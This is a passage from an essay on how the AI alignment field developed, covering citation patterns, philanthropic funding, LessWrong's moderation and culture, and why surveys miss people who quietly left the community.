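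The change is visible in what later researchers cite. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviews 94 papers to examine how the field thinks about human values. It starts from four papers that it treats as canonical, each with more than 1,000 citations. All four are machine-learning papers from 2017 to 2022 about training systems with human feedback or making language models helpful and harmless, and none came from MIRI. Citation counts favour machine learning, which has far more researchers than the theory of ideal agents, so the choice is better evidence of where the field grew than of which ideas were best.

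But the newcomers had some ties to the forums. Christiano wrote on LessWrong, and Amodei had commented on a draft of Karnofsky's 2012 critique. The forums may have helped persuade such people that AI was dangerous without determining how they would study the danger. That would still be an influence on research, but it would have come from an argument the forums promoted rather than one they removed.

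Funders had more direct control over research than moderators did. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI. The Future Fund added a great deal of money in 2022 before FTX went bankrupt and the fund dissolved. Ahmed told Overthink that the field would not have attracted so much public attention without hundreds of millions of dollars from sympathetic philanthropies.

Funders did not simply follow the founders' wishes. A LessWrong commenter complained that almost nobody who had created or shaped the field could still get money from Open Philanthropy, and named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson among the people it would turn down. This was one insider's guess, mostly about grants that were never up for decision. If it is roughly right, Yudkowsky and Hanson, his best-known critic, had both lost favour with the main funder, regardless of their standing on LessWrong.

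Critics could also reach researchers directly, as Hibbard and Loosemore did at academic meetings. Most people in AI were not reading the forums. In a survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AIs with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. LessWrong's moderators could hardly have controlled what experts knew if those experts had never heard of one of the forum's basic terms.

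By 2026 other institutions linked the field together. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper from that year, maps collaboration on AI safety publications and finds that researchers with both academic and commercial credentials connect the universities with the companies. These researchers can bring in ideas that were poorly received on LessWrong, though companies and universities have their own reasons to ignore such ideas.

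People also neglect some proposals because they expect them to fail. Dai blamed the early field for not stressing that researchers might not be able to solve alignment in time without a long pause in AI development. A reader replied that they had believed since the early 1990s that a pause long enough to be useful was impossible, and still believed it. That belief would have discouraged work on a pause even on a list with no moderators.

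### People who left without a word

None of this evidence covers people who stopped posting, or never started, because they expected a bad reception. Surveys usually miss them. Suppose 100 people join a forum, and half of them doubt its main argument. Over the next few years, 40 of the doubters leave, along with 10 of the others. If the remaining 50 are then surveyed, only 20% will have doubts. It will look as if debate persuaded most of the doubters, even if nobody changed their mind.

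Most of the available surveys, including the three described here, didn't set out to find people who had left the field, so they can't show how many left or why. In late 2020 Open Philanthropy invited and surveyed about 200 people to learn what had brought them into work on the long-term future and helped them there. Most were already involved or interested. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 people, all alignment researchers. The 17 people in *Big Picture AI Safety* all accepted, at least to some extent, that AI was an existential risk.

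LessWrong's own surveys are not much more help. The 2016 survey is the best of them for this purpose because it reached more than 3,000 people and included former readers. But former readers who still answer a site's survey are probably on better terms with it than those who don't. *2020 LessWrong Demographics Survey Results* (Jacobs, 2020) reports an unofficial survey with only 61 respondents, and the 2023 community survey had 558.

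*The Seeker's Game*, a set of interviews from the San Francisco Bay Area, describes a writer at the edges of the community, called Adrian, who develops his ideas through parables and free association. Before posting on LessWrong, he rewrites everything, adding citations and orderly arguments that played no part in his thinking, because he expects rationalists might dismiss the original. No moderator told him to do this. The rewritten post may well be clearer, but it misleads readers about how he reached his conclusion. Someone less willing to rewrite their ideas this way might not post at all.

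One effective altruist did explain publicly why they had become estranged from the movement. They strongly disagreed with predictions that AGI was near, felt alienated as the subject took over the movement, and concluded that they now disagreed with most of what effective altruism was about. They blamed the movement's shift toward AGI and the spread of LessWrong's culture, not a ban. People may leave for these reasons under any moderation policy, and the movement then loses their objections.

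A better survey would start from the archives. Researchers could list everyone who posted at least a few times on SL4 or early LessWrong, pick out those who had objected to the dominant framing, and check whether they stopped posting sooner than similar members who accepted it. They could then trace and interview members of both groups about why they left and what they worked on afterwards. If the objectors left no sooner than the others, moderation probably did little to drive them away. If they left much sooner, the interviews might distinguish those who feared a ban from those who were tired of losing arguments or had found something they preferred to do. Even this method would miss people who read the rules and never posted.
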